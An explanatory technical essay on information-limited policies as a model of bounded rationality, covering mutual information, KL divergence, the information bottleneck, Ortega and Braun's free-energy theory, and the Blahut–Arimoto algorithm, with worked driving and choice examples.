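# Limiting the information a policy uses: bounded rationality and spurious features

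## Background: policies, bits and bounded rationality

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. An information-limited policy earns reward while using few bits of information about the situation. In economics, psychology and computer science, researchers use this idea as a theory of bounded rationality, which describes how people and machines act well when their time, memory, computing power or information is limited. In machine learning, researchers use it as a training method, hoping that a network penalized for every bit it uses will stop relying on irrelevant or misleading parts of its input.

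A lane-keeping system can take in far more bits than it puts out. PilotNet, the steering network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), takes one image from a front-facing camera and outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) uses colour images of 640 × 480 pixels, each of which holds about 7.4 million bits at the usual 8 bits per colour channel. It crops the top third of each image, which mainly shows sky, shrinks the rest to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks three successive frames so that the network can pick up the vehicle's speed. The network still receives about half a million bits and outputs only one or two numbers.

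Steering itself needs very few of them. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, modelled a rider on a winding trail whose control loop carries at most R bits per time step. Leaving delays aside, the worst-case distance from the centre of the trail, as a multiple of the largest disturbance in one step, cannot fall below 1/(2^R − 1). That is 1 for one bit, 0.14 for three bits and 0.03 for five, so after a handful of bits there is little left to gain. (The formula takes the rider's position on the trail as given. Working that position out from an image may take a great deal of computation, which is a different cost.)

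Humans also take in far more information than their behaviour expresses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimates of about a billion bits per second for sensory input and about 10 for behavioural output, though other researchers dispute the second figure. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that in typing, the choice of key counts but a slight difference in how hard it is pressed does not, because the text comes out the same.

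### Policies and the measures of information

Write S for the situation, A for the action and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. The reward r(s,a) is a number that scores the action, and the agent's expected reward is its average over situations and actions:

E[r] = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a)

Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian in the road half the time and a clear road the other half, and it can either brake or drive on. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action earns 0. A policy that chooses the right action 90% of the time in each situation has an expected reward of 0.9, while a policy that always brakes has an expected reward of 0.5.

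Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits when the logarithm has base 2:

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For a policy it is the entropy of the actions minus the entropy that remains once the situation is known:

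I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The 90% policy brakes half the time overall, so H(A) is 1 bit. Once the situation is known, the entropy of its action is 0.47 bits, the same as for the nine-in-ten coin. The difference, 0.53 bits, is its policy complexity. A policy that is always right has a complexity of 1 bit, and one that always brakes has a complexity of zero because its action does not depend on the road.

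KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence KL(p‖q) is 0.53 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the same divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions.

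The figure 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the action probabilities in each situation and the action probabilities overall. Those overall probabilities can serve as the agent's default behaviour, which is how it acts when it uses no information about the present situation. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) restates a lemma that any other default makes the average divergence larger. If the car's default were to brake nine times in ten, the average divergence for the same 90% policy would be 1.27 bits instead of 0.53.

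An information limit joins reward and bits in one objective, which the agent maximises:

E[r] − λ I(S;A)

The number λ is the price of information, the reward an agent must gain to justify using one more bit. Its effect is visible even with only three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Expected reward | Bits | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
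| Right nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Always brakes | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a penalty of 0.3 per bit, the second policy's occasional mistakes lose less reward than the penalty for the information that would prevent them. At a penalty of 1, the best of the three policies is the one that never looks at the road. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the penalty and the reward are right, and a reward of 0 for hitting a pedestrian is plainly too high.

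### Expected utility and the ways to fall short of it

The classical standard of rational choice does not penalise an agent for using information. Under this standard, an agent should maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome (reward plays the same role in machine learning). An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 on average to someone who cares only about money. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists these conditions: the agent can rank all options without cycles, no option is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third option into two bets does not reverse their order.

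Finding the maximum can be infeasible. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give the example of picking the longest straw from a collection. An agent can measure every straw in a collection of ten but not in a vast, disordered heap, which has no structure that would allow a shortcut. Even when a problem has structure, exact calculation can be impractical. Herbert Simon, the economist who coined the term "bounded rationality", pointed out in the 1950s that exact calculation in chess would run through more positions than there are molecules in the universe. A program that does the full calculation chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, and by then it has lost on time. The lane-keeping camera raises the same difficulty, because a table with one row for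 every possible half-million-bit input would have 2 to the power of half a million rows.

Simon's own answer was satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, a threshold for what counts as good enough, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone who decides that 20 centimetres is enough can draw straws from the heap until one is that long. How many draws this takes depends on the share of long straws in the heap, not on its size. The rule is easy to follow and describes a good deal of real behaviour, such as choosing a parking space, but it doesn't specify how to set the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems, but that this work produced no general method for designing limited agents.

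Other researchers kept optimisation but changed what is optimised. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility minus a penalty for deliberation. This requires the agent to reason about its own reasoning, which also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies to programs rather than actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the highest expected utility among all those its machine can run. Such a program exists by definition, even for chess on a small computer, but it can be hard to find. Another school, led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, gives up general optimisation in favour of simple heuristics, such as adding up the cues for and against an option with equal weights. When data are scarce, equal weights often predict better than carefully fitted ones.

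Limiting information is one of the approaches to bounded rationality in which the agent still optimises. In Ortega and colleagues' formulation, the agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty on the KL divergence between its choice probabilities before and after deliberation. They derive this objective from a model of search and call it free energy. The penalty depends on how much the choice probabilities change, regardless of the computation that produced the change. Two chess players who respond to every position in the same way therefore use the same number of bits, even if one thinks for an hour and the other moves at a glance.

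### The information bottleneck

The best-known information limit in machine learning began as a theory of summaries and did not involve an agent. Claude Shannon's information theory deals with transmitting bits and leaves aside which bits matter to the receiver. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek wanted to define relevance, and they used speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the information about the words. It would still be a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Relevance therefore has to be defined with respect to a second variable, which the analyst must specify.

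Let X be the input, Y the variable that defines relevance and T the summary. (The paper writes T as an X with a tilde.) The information bottleneck chooses the probabilities p(t|x) that minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The objective is to choose a summary T of X that minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y). The first term penalises the information T retains about X, and the second favours information about Y. At β = 0 every input gets the same summary, and as β grows the summary becomes arbitrarily detailed. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the problem into maximising I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T), where λ = 1/β is the penalty for each bit of information about X that T retains. Since T comes from X alone, it cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

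Tishby and colleagues also worked out the form of the best summary:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)))

The formula assigns an input to the codes whose predictions about Y are closest to its own. If Y is the word spoken, two speakers' recordings of the same word share a code because both predict the same transcript, and the code leaves out differences in pitch and accent. The KL divergence in the exponent follows from the derivation rather than being assumed. The formula is circular because the predictions p(y|t) themselves depend on the assignment, so in practice one computes the quantities in turn and repeats.

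The versions for agents preserve reward, which is quite different from preserving information. Suppose the car brakes whenever the road is clear and drives on whenever a pedestrian is in the way. Its actions carry a full bit about the road, as much as a perfect driver's, but its expected reward is zero. The actions would work perfectly as a summary T, because a reader could swap the labels, but they are the worst possible behaviour. A measure of information also ignores how bad each mistake is. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is a hundred times worse than braking on a clear road, only the reward reflects that.

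Formally, the agent's problem is closer to rate–distortion theory, the older framework that Tishby and colleagues started from. There one minimises I(X;T) plus β times the average distortion, which measures how badly the code t represents the input x. Replacing X with the situation S, T with the action A, and distortion with negative reward gives E[r] − λ I(S;A), up to a constant factor. Tishby and colleagues moved away from this set-up because nobody knows the right distortion function for speech or images, but an agent with a reward function already has one.

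Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, solve the agent's problem for a micro-organism that swims at constant speed towards food while random jolts turn it off course. They maximise its average speed towards the food minus a constant times the mutual information per unit of time between its heading and its turns. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, receives only about a hundredth of a bit per run in a weak gradient. When the organism cannot sense on which side the food lies, sudden turns work better than gradual steering. At low information rates, reversing direction needs half as much information as turning to a random new heading to reach the same average speed towards the food. The calculation has no target variable Y, and the value of information about the heading is how much it increases that average speed.

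### Core features, spurious features and irrelevant detail

Both objectives value a part of the input by its use under particular conditions, and conditions change. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its image takes in the windshield and the dashboard, and on the dashboard a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings well by braking when the light is on. On the road the rule fails, because the light now waits for the network to brake and the network waits for the light. With the dashboard masked, a network of the same design attends to the road and drives well. (Their experiments on games and simulated control tasks found the same pattern.)

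The pedestrian in the road is a core feature because it determines the right action even when conditions change. The brake light is a spurious feature, which predicts the right action in training but not afterwards. The shape of the clouds is an irrelevant detail because it does not predict the right action even in training. De Haan and colleagues divide the input into the causes of the driver's actions and "nuisance variables", which include both the light and the clouds. To analyse an information limit, we have to distinguish spurious features from irrelevant details.

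Suppose that half the recorded frames call for braking, that a pedestrian is present in exactly those frames, and that the light agrees with the right action in 95% of frames because it lags slightly behind the driver's foot. Then the pedestrian carries 1 bit about the right action, the light 0.71 bits and the clouds none. With only a few recordings, the clouds might line up with braking by chance, and they would then act as a spurious feature. New recordings of the same human driver would give the same figures and would not reveal the problem. Once the network drives, the pedestrian still carries 1 bit, but the light never comes on and so carries none. An information bottleneck fitted to the recordings, with the driver's action as Y, would therefore classify the light as relevant, and so would an objective that rewards the network for matching the driver.

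## Why limited information is offered as a model of limited rationality

Real agents have limited time, memory and energy, and a limit on bits is not an obvious stand-in for any of these. Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and their co-authors have given the most developed argument for using one. Their argument concerns a single decision, in which an agent starts with default probabilities Q(x) for the options x, deliberates, and ends with new probabilities P(x). It begins with a puzzle about the effort of thinking, moves to a model of search, and arrives at a penalty on the KL divergence between P and Q. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) uses this result to model how people choose when a machine assists them.

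### An agent that cannot count its own costs

We could describe a chess player with ten minutes left as maximising U − C, where U is the value of a move and C is the cost of finding it. Ortega and colleagues object that U − C is just another quantity to maximise, U′. Maximising U′ also takes effort, with its own cost C′, so an agent that wants to account for this must maximise U′ − C′, which again takes effort. This regress never ends, so the agent never accounts for all its costs. I. J. Good's penalty for deliberation leads to the same regress if the agent itself has to subtract it.

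They avoid this problem by keeping the agent ignorant of its costs. The agent tries to maximise plain U and keeps improving its answer until its resources run out, at a moment it cannot foresee, and it must act on its current answer. Formally, nature secretly picks one penalty from a set. The agent works through the solutions for the possible penalties in order of rising cost, and the search ends when it reaches the one nature picked. To an observer, the resulting choice looks like a deliberate attempt to maximise U − C, although the agent never calculated C. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make this ignorance an explicit assumption and regard it as the fundamental difference from Stuart Russell's work on agents that reason about their own reasoning.

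This stops the regress, but an agent that never weighs its costs has no particular reason to spend its resources well. A chess player who examines the legal moves in alphabetical order until time runs out is an interrupted agent too, and hardly a model of good play under limits. Nor does it count for much that an observer can describe the behaviour as a trade-off. Ortega and colleagues themselves remark that, for any policy whatever, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. They still have to show that a sensible search leads to one trade-off in particular. (The regress is also less of a worry in engineering, where a designer fixes the price of information and trains the agent beforehand.)

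### From random search to the free energy

In this model of search, the agent draws straws at random from a heap until it hits a target. If each draw hits the target with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, or eight if the target makes up an eighth of the heap.

They then ask what form the cost of such a search can take, and they impose three conditions:

- The cost depends only on the probability p, and changes continuously with it.
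- Costs add up over stages. Narrowing 64 straws down to 8 and then 8 down to 1 costs as much in total as going from 64 to 1 directly.
- The cost falls as the target becomes more likely.

The probabilities of successive stages multiply (1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64) while their costs add, so the cost function f has to satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only logarithms do that:

cost = −λ log p = λ log(expected number of draws)

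The conditions do not fix the positive constant λ. Under them, a target of one in eight requires 3 bits' worth and a target of one in 64 requires 6.

To get from targets to choices, Ortega and colleagues picture the default Q as a region that the options divide into slices, with a larger slice for a more probable option. The final probabilities P correspond to a smaller region inside it, which may take up much of one slice and little of another. The cost of narrowing the large region down to the small one then splits into two parts. One is the average cost of narrowing down within a slice. The other is λ times the KL divergence of P from Q, and it arises because the agent does not know beforehand in which slice it will end up. They now define the utility of an option as minus the cost within its slice, plus a constant. With that definition, minimising the total cost of the search amounts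 to maximising

F = Σ_x P(x)U(x) − λ Σ_x P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

which is their free energy, with λ as the price of information.

The definition of utility is the least natural step, because a long straw is no easier to find than a short one. Utility matches ease of search only if the agent searches in a way that makes them match, for example by accepting good options more readily. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, avoid this step by treating utility and probability as independent from the start and deriving only the cost from conditions.

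The solution follows from a short calculation. At the maximum of F, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help, which means that U(x) − λ log[P(x)/Q(x)] must have the same value for every option. Rearranging gives

P(x) = Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Here the logarithm is natural and λ is a price per nat. For a price per bit, 2 replaces e.)

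Suppose an agent has three options with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, a default probability of one third for each, and λ = 0.5. The factors exp(U/λ) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the agent chooses the options with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its expected utility is 0.79, and its probabilities diverge from the default by 0.27 nats, or 0.38 bits. Subtracting λ times the divergence in nats leaves 0.65. An agent that keeps to the default without deliberating gets 0.50 and has no penalty. An agent that always picks the best option gets 1, but its divergence is 1.10 nats, or 1.58 bits, which leaves 0.45, less than the default agent gets.

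As λ approaches zero, the penalty on information vanishes and the agent always picks the best option. At λ = 0.1 it does so 99% of the time. As λ grows without bound, P approaches Q, and at λ = 5 the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Ortega and colleagues also allow negative values of λ, for which the same formula shifts probability toward the worst options, to model a hostile environment.

### A sampling algorithm

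The formula for P seems to require the utility of every option, which a limited agent cannot collect. Rejection sampling gets round this. The agent draws an option from the default Q and accepts it with probability

exp[(U(x) − U*)/λ]

where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option it draws again, and it acts on the first option it accepts. In the example it always accepts the best option, accepts the middle one 37% of the time and the worst one 14% of the time. Half of all draws succeed, so it needs two draws on average, and its choices have exactly the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

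The procedure resembles Simon's satisficing with a blurred threshold. It can run in parallel, because the agent may draw many options at once and take any that pass. The number of draws needed depends on how utilities are spread over the options, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Here the formulas give an average of 19 draws at λ = 0.1, with an expected utility of 0.89. Halving λ roughly doubles the average to 39 draws and raises the expected utility to 0.95.

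The algorithm requires the agent to know two things, which is hard to reconcile with the argument behind it. First, the agent has to know U*, the utility of the best option, before it has found that option. If it guesses too low, its choices no longer have the right probabilities, and if it guesses one unit too high in the three-option example, the average number of draws rises from 2 to 15. Second, the agent has to know λ, which appears in the acceptance rule and sets how utility trades off against information. The interrupted agent in the argument knew nothing about this trade-off.

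Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a search that is interrupted. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, remembers the highest number so far and keeps it when the drawing stops after m draws. Let F(v) be the share of balls with numbers below v. When the numbers form a continuous range, the probability of ending with v is proportional to its default probability times exp[(m − 1) log F(v)]. This is the free-energy solution with λ = 1/(m − 1) for an agent whose utility is log F(v). An interrupted search can therefore match the free-energy solution exactly if utility depends on a ball's rank in the urn in this way. For other utilities, Ortega and Braun prove only that the search's choice probabilities and the free-energy solution converge as the number of draws grows. With that many draws, both agents almost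 always choose the best option, so the theorem has little bearing on an agent that can make only a few.

### Physical and adversarial readings

The term "free energy" comes from thermodynamics, where it measures how much of a system's energy can do work. Ortega and Braun take the connection literally. They imagine a single gas molecule in a box at constant temperature, with the upper and lower parts of the box standing for two answers to a question. A piston sets the answer to "upper" by pushing the molecule into that part. If the upper part is a fraction p of the volume, the push takes at least kT ln(1/p) of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Fixing one bit at room temperature takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If utility is energy, λ is kT. This is an instance of Landauer's principle, which ties units of information to units of energy.

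Coins, doors and trains can also store a bit, and Ortega and Braun model them as boxes with a higher price per bit. The logarithm is less convincing there. If a train is equally likely to face north or south, making it face north takes half a turn's worth of work on average, and if it faces north only a quarter of the time, it takes three quarters. The work rises by half while the logarithm doubles. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, are more cautious and attribute the shared name mainly to the similar form of the equations. (Neuroscientists use the term for yet another quantity, variational free energy, which measures how far a trial distribution departs from a reference function.)

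Ortega and Lee found an interpretation of the same objective that doesn't assume limited computing power. An imaginary adversary sees the agent's probabilities and subtracts an amount from each option's utility, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. The agent's best strategy in this game is to maximise free energy. In the three-option example, the adversary subtracts 0.35 from the utility of the best option and adds 0.15 and 0.65 to the other two, up to a common constant, so that all three end up worth 0.65 and the agent is indifferent between them. In this interpretation, even an agent with unlimited time to think would randomise, to protect itself against a hostile environment.

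The same probabilities can also arise in other ways. Ortega and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 result that choices of this form arise when a certain kind of random noise is added to the utilities. So an observer who sees someone choose three options with frequencies of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 cannot infer from those figures alone that the person was saving information.

### The default and the single price

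The default has as much influence on the outcome as the price does, and the argument so far leaves it unexplained. With the same utilities and λ = 0.5, the three-option agent behaves quite differently from different starting points:

| Default for the options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 | Final probabilities | Expected utility | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
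| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.41, 0.15, 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The agent with the good default looks far more rational than the one with the bad default but uses a quarter as much information. A grandmaster who plays a memorised opening uses almost none, because years of study have gone into the default. The theory does not count the effort of that study.

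*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) gives a partial answer. If the agent faces many situations, the best default is its own average behaviour, and the penalty becomes policy complexity. This works only if the agent knows how often each situation occurs. Gottwald and Braun (2019) prove that when the agent has to estimate those frequencies from experience, Bayesian inference leads to the best default. But the objective again leaves out the work of doing the inference, and a decision that comes up only once has no average behaviour to serve as a default. In some applications the default is given. In language-model training, for example, it is an earlier version of the model.

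Another difficulty is that λ is a single number. Ortega and colleagues assume that every factor that limits deliberation ultimately reduces to it. Economists have kept such factors separate. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites Roy Radner's list of observation, computation, memory, communication and delay. In their 2020 paper, Gottwald and Braun concede that a penalty that doesn't depend on how the agent got from Q to P can represent only one resource at a time, such as processing time. When time, memory and power all vary, the penalty doesn't show how to trade one for another.

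The theory allows more than one trade-off parameter λ. Ortega and Braun assign a separate λ to each node of a decision tree, and Gottwald and Braun assign one to each member of a group of cooperating agents. This helps when some stages of a decision are more constrained than others, but within each stage a single λ still represents the limits on time, memory and electricity together.

### Random search, organised search and the logarithm

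Much real search has structure that makes it faster. Someone who looks up a name in an alphabetical list of a million opens it in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats. This takes about 20 steps, while drawing names at random takes a million draws on average. Ortega and colleagues restrict their model to sets without such structure, so the example does not refute them. But it does show a mismatch between their model of search and their measure of effort. They model search as random draws but measure its effort with a logarithm, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, which is the number of steps in the organised search.

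If cost is measured in time, random search violates the condition that costs add up over stages. Suppose each draw takes a second. Finding one straw among 64 then takes 64 seconds on average. If the straws lie in eight bundles of eight and the agent can search for the right bundle first, it needs an average of eight seconds to find the bundle and eight to find the straw, or 16 in all. The condition requires both routes to have the same cost, so search time cannot be the measure of cost.

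The difference affects how long an agent should keep searching. In the urn with a continuous range of numbers, keeping the best of 35 draws uses 3.7 bits and keeping the best of 70 uses 4.7. If each bit carries a fixed penalty, the second 35 draws add only about a quarter as much penalty as the first 35, though they take just as long. For an urn with the numbers 1 to 10, Ortega and Braun instead apply a constant penalty of 0.02 per draw and find that the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. A constant penalty per draw is the natural choice when the searcher's time is limited, but it grows in proportion to the number of draws, while the information penalty grows logarithmically.

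Gottwald and Braun's 2019 paper contains the best defence of the logarithm, and it does not rely on random search. They build every decision out of elementary computations. Each one moves some probability from an option the agent has come to disfavour to one it has come to favour, which makes the probabilities a little more unequal relative to the default. Many measures rise with every such step, and any of them can serve as a measure of the effort a decision takes. For a broad family of these measures, making a decision in one go takes at least as much effort as making it in stages, so a better procedure can reduce the effort. KL divergence is the only one, up to a constant factor, for which dividing the decision into stages makes no difference. Gottwald and Braun suggest that it therefore measures the part of the effort that no improvement in procedure can remove. If choosing between two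 equally likely options takes one unit of effort, then choosing one of 2^k equally likely options takes at least k units under every measure in the family. They leave open under which conditions a measure of effort always equals a multiple of KL divergence plus a non-negative term.

### Bits and computation

Even a minimum that holds for every procedure may be far below the resources an agent actually needs. For example, whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so an agent that starts with even odds and ends up certain of the right answer has used one bit. (A default that favors the wrong answer raises the figure for a single question, but an agent whose default matches the frequency of the two answers uses at most one bit on average.) Yet finding the answer may take more computation than any machine can perform. By contrast, copying out a random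 thousand-digit number takes 3,322 bits but very little computation.

The gap arises because Ortega and colleagues assume, in their model of search, that the agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps, as one measures a straw. Their cost therefore reflects how many candidates the agent has to examine, but not the work of examining each one. This is reasonable for straws, but the chess question has only two candidates, "yes" and "no". Random sampling would find the right one in two draws on average, and all the difficulty lies in recognising that it is right.

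The proponents do not claim to have closed this gap. Ortega and Braun left the relation between their costs and the time and memory that algorithms need to future work, and three years later Ortega and colleagues still described the exact relation as unknown. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* instead keeps the agent's utility and beliefs from the classical theory and examines whether an algorithm could carry out the calculation, a question that counting bits does not address.

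The chess question is consistent with information being a lower bound on effort, since solving it takes at least as much effort as one bit implies. The problem arises when the objective uses the bound in place of the actual effort. At λ = 0.5 per nat, the penalty for one bit is 0.35, so an agent that gains 0.5 by answering correctly instead of guessing would count a complete analysis of the position as a net gain. An agent cannot use an objective to decide which problems are worth its time if the objective underestimates the effort for some by a few per cent and for others by many orders of magnitude.

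Gottwald and Braun offered a different defence in 2018, calling KL divergence "a proxy for any resource measure" and arguing that any resource must grow with the amount of information processed. Their 2019 paper proves a version of this for a single decision. As λ falls, the optimal probabilities require more resources by every measure the paper allows, not only by KL divergence. The proof does not extend to comparisons between decisions. For example, copying a long number takes thousands of times as many bits as answering the chess question but far less work.

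By 2020 Gottwald and Braun were making a weaker claim. They present the trade-off as a baseline against which to compare real agents, much as thermodynamics and coding theory set limits without describing a machine that reaches them. Used this way, the objective doesn't depend on interruption or random search. Mathematically, no agent with a uniform default can get more than 0.79 out of the three options while diverging from the default by 0.38 bits, however it works inside. How much this tells us about a particular agent depends on whether information is what limits it. Information is the limit if the agent's observations have to pass through a narrow channel before they can affect its actions, as when a sensor controls a motor over a slow connection. The baseline is still correct for an agent that sees everything at once and has too little time to work out what follows from it, but that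 agent may fall far below the baseline for reasons unrelated to information.

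## How an agent spends limited information across situations

An agent that meets many situations can use more information in some of them than in others. Ortega and colleagues' model of a single decision can't represent this, because it has only one set of options and a given default. With many situations, the agent starts from the same default in each, and the penalty applies to the average information it uses. It can then stay close to the default where that works well and use more information where the default would lose a lot of reward.

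### The best default

The best default for many situations, as noted earlier, is the agent's own average behaviour. To see why, let p(s) be the probability of situation s, q(a) the default, and p(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s) the share of all decisions in which the agent takes action a. Splitting log[π(a|s)/q(a)] into log[π(a|s)/p(a)] + log[p(a)/q(a)] and averaging gives

Σ_s p(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖q)

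Only the last term depends on the default. It is zero when q(a) = p(a), which leaves only a penalty on policy complexity. For the car that brakes half the time, a default of braking nine times in ten makes this term 0.74 bits.

Choosing the policy and the default together therefore amounts to maximising E[r] − λ I(S;A), and Gottwald and Braun give the solution:

π(a|s) = p(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

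This formula has the same form as the one for a single decision, and λ is again the penalty per nat. But each situation now has its own Z, and p(a) depends on what the agent does in all situations. If the car brakes more often on clear roads, braking becomes more common overall, so braking for a pedestrian takes less information.

Because of this circularity, one has to find the solution by repetition. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972 for problems in communication:

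1. Start with any default that gives every action some probability.
2. In each situation, multiply the default probability of each action by exp(r(s,a)/λ), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over the situations, weighted by p(s), and make the result the new default.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the default stops changing.

Step 2 finds the best policy for the current default and step 3 finds the best default for the current policy, so the objective never falls. The objective also has no local maxima below the global maximum where the algorithm could get stuck. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) proves that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/M, where M is the number of rounds. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero in every later round,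 which is the reason for the condition in step 1.

Running the algorithm takes far more computation than following the policy it produces. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* that every round uses the reward of every action in every situation. An agent short of computing power could not run the algorithm itself, but a designer or a long period of learning might give it the resulting policy.

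### A common situation and a rare one

Suppose an agent meets one situation 80% of the time and another 20%. Each situation has its own right action, which earns 1, and the wrong action earns 0. Let λ be 0.5 per nat, so exp(1/λ) is 7.39.

The agent starts with an even default, so the first round gives the right action a probability of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, in both situations. The agent then takes the common action (the right one in the common situation) in 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of all decisions. With 73% as the new default, the next rounds give 81%, 85% and 87%, eventually settling at 89%. By then the agent is right 98% of the time in the common situation and 47% in the rare one.

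The final policy has the same expected reward as the first-round policy, 0.88, but its complexity is 0.19 bits, down from 0.32. The agent uses less information because it makes more of its mistakes in the rare situation and fewer in the common one.

Other prices give the following optimal policies:

| λ per nat | Right in the common situation | Right in the rare situation | Expected reward | Bits |
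|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 93% | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 47% | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| above 0.72 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The last row is exact. With k = exp(1/λ), solving the two equations for the policy and the default gives the overall share of the common action as (0.8k − 0.2)/(k − 1). This share reaches 1 at k = 4, where λ = 1/ln 4, about 0.72 per nat or exactly 0.5 per bit. At any higher λ, the best policy ignores the situation and always takes the common action.

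An agent with a fixed even default has no such cut-off. At λ = 1 it is still right 73% of the time in both situations, so its expected reward is 0.73, less than the 0.80 it would earn by ignoring which situation it is in.

If the common situation has probability p instead of 0.8, the cut-off is 1/ln[p/(1 − p)]. It is 0.22 when the other situation occurs once in a hundred decisions, 0.14 for once in a thousand and 0.07 for once in a million. So an agent with a low penalty on information still responds to very rare situations, even when they are worth no more than common ones.

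The size of the reward matters much more than rarity. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian once in a thousand decisions, and braking then earns 100, while driving on along a clear road earns 1 and mistakes earn 0. Always driving on is the best policy only if

0.999 exp(−1/λ) + 0.001 exp(100/λ) ≤ 1

which holds for λ above about 28. If the designer had scored both right actions as 1, the car would stop responding to pedestrians at a price of 0.14, about two hundred times lower. An information limit therefore makes it more important that the reward reflects how bad each mistake is. Without a limit, both reward functions lead to the same policy.

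### The reward–complexity curve

Each penalty per bit of complexity gives one policy. Plotting these policies' expected rewards against their complexity produces the reward–complexity curve, which shows the highest expected reward at each level of complexity. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the curve starts at 0.80 for zero bits and rises to 0.85 at 0.1 bits, 0.88 at 0.2 and 0.94 at 0.4. It reaches 1 at 0.72 bits, the entropy of the situation, and stays flat after that.

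The curve never bends upwards, so each further bit adds no more reward than the one before. This is because an agent could toss a coin to decide which of two policies to follow. Its expected reward would be the average of theirs and its complexity no more than the average, so the best policy at that average complexity must do at least as well. In the example, the first 0.1 bits add 0.045 to the reward and the last 0.1 bits add only 0.013. The slope at each point equals the value of λ at which the policy there is optimal.

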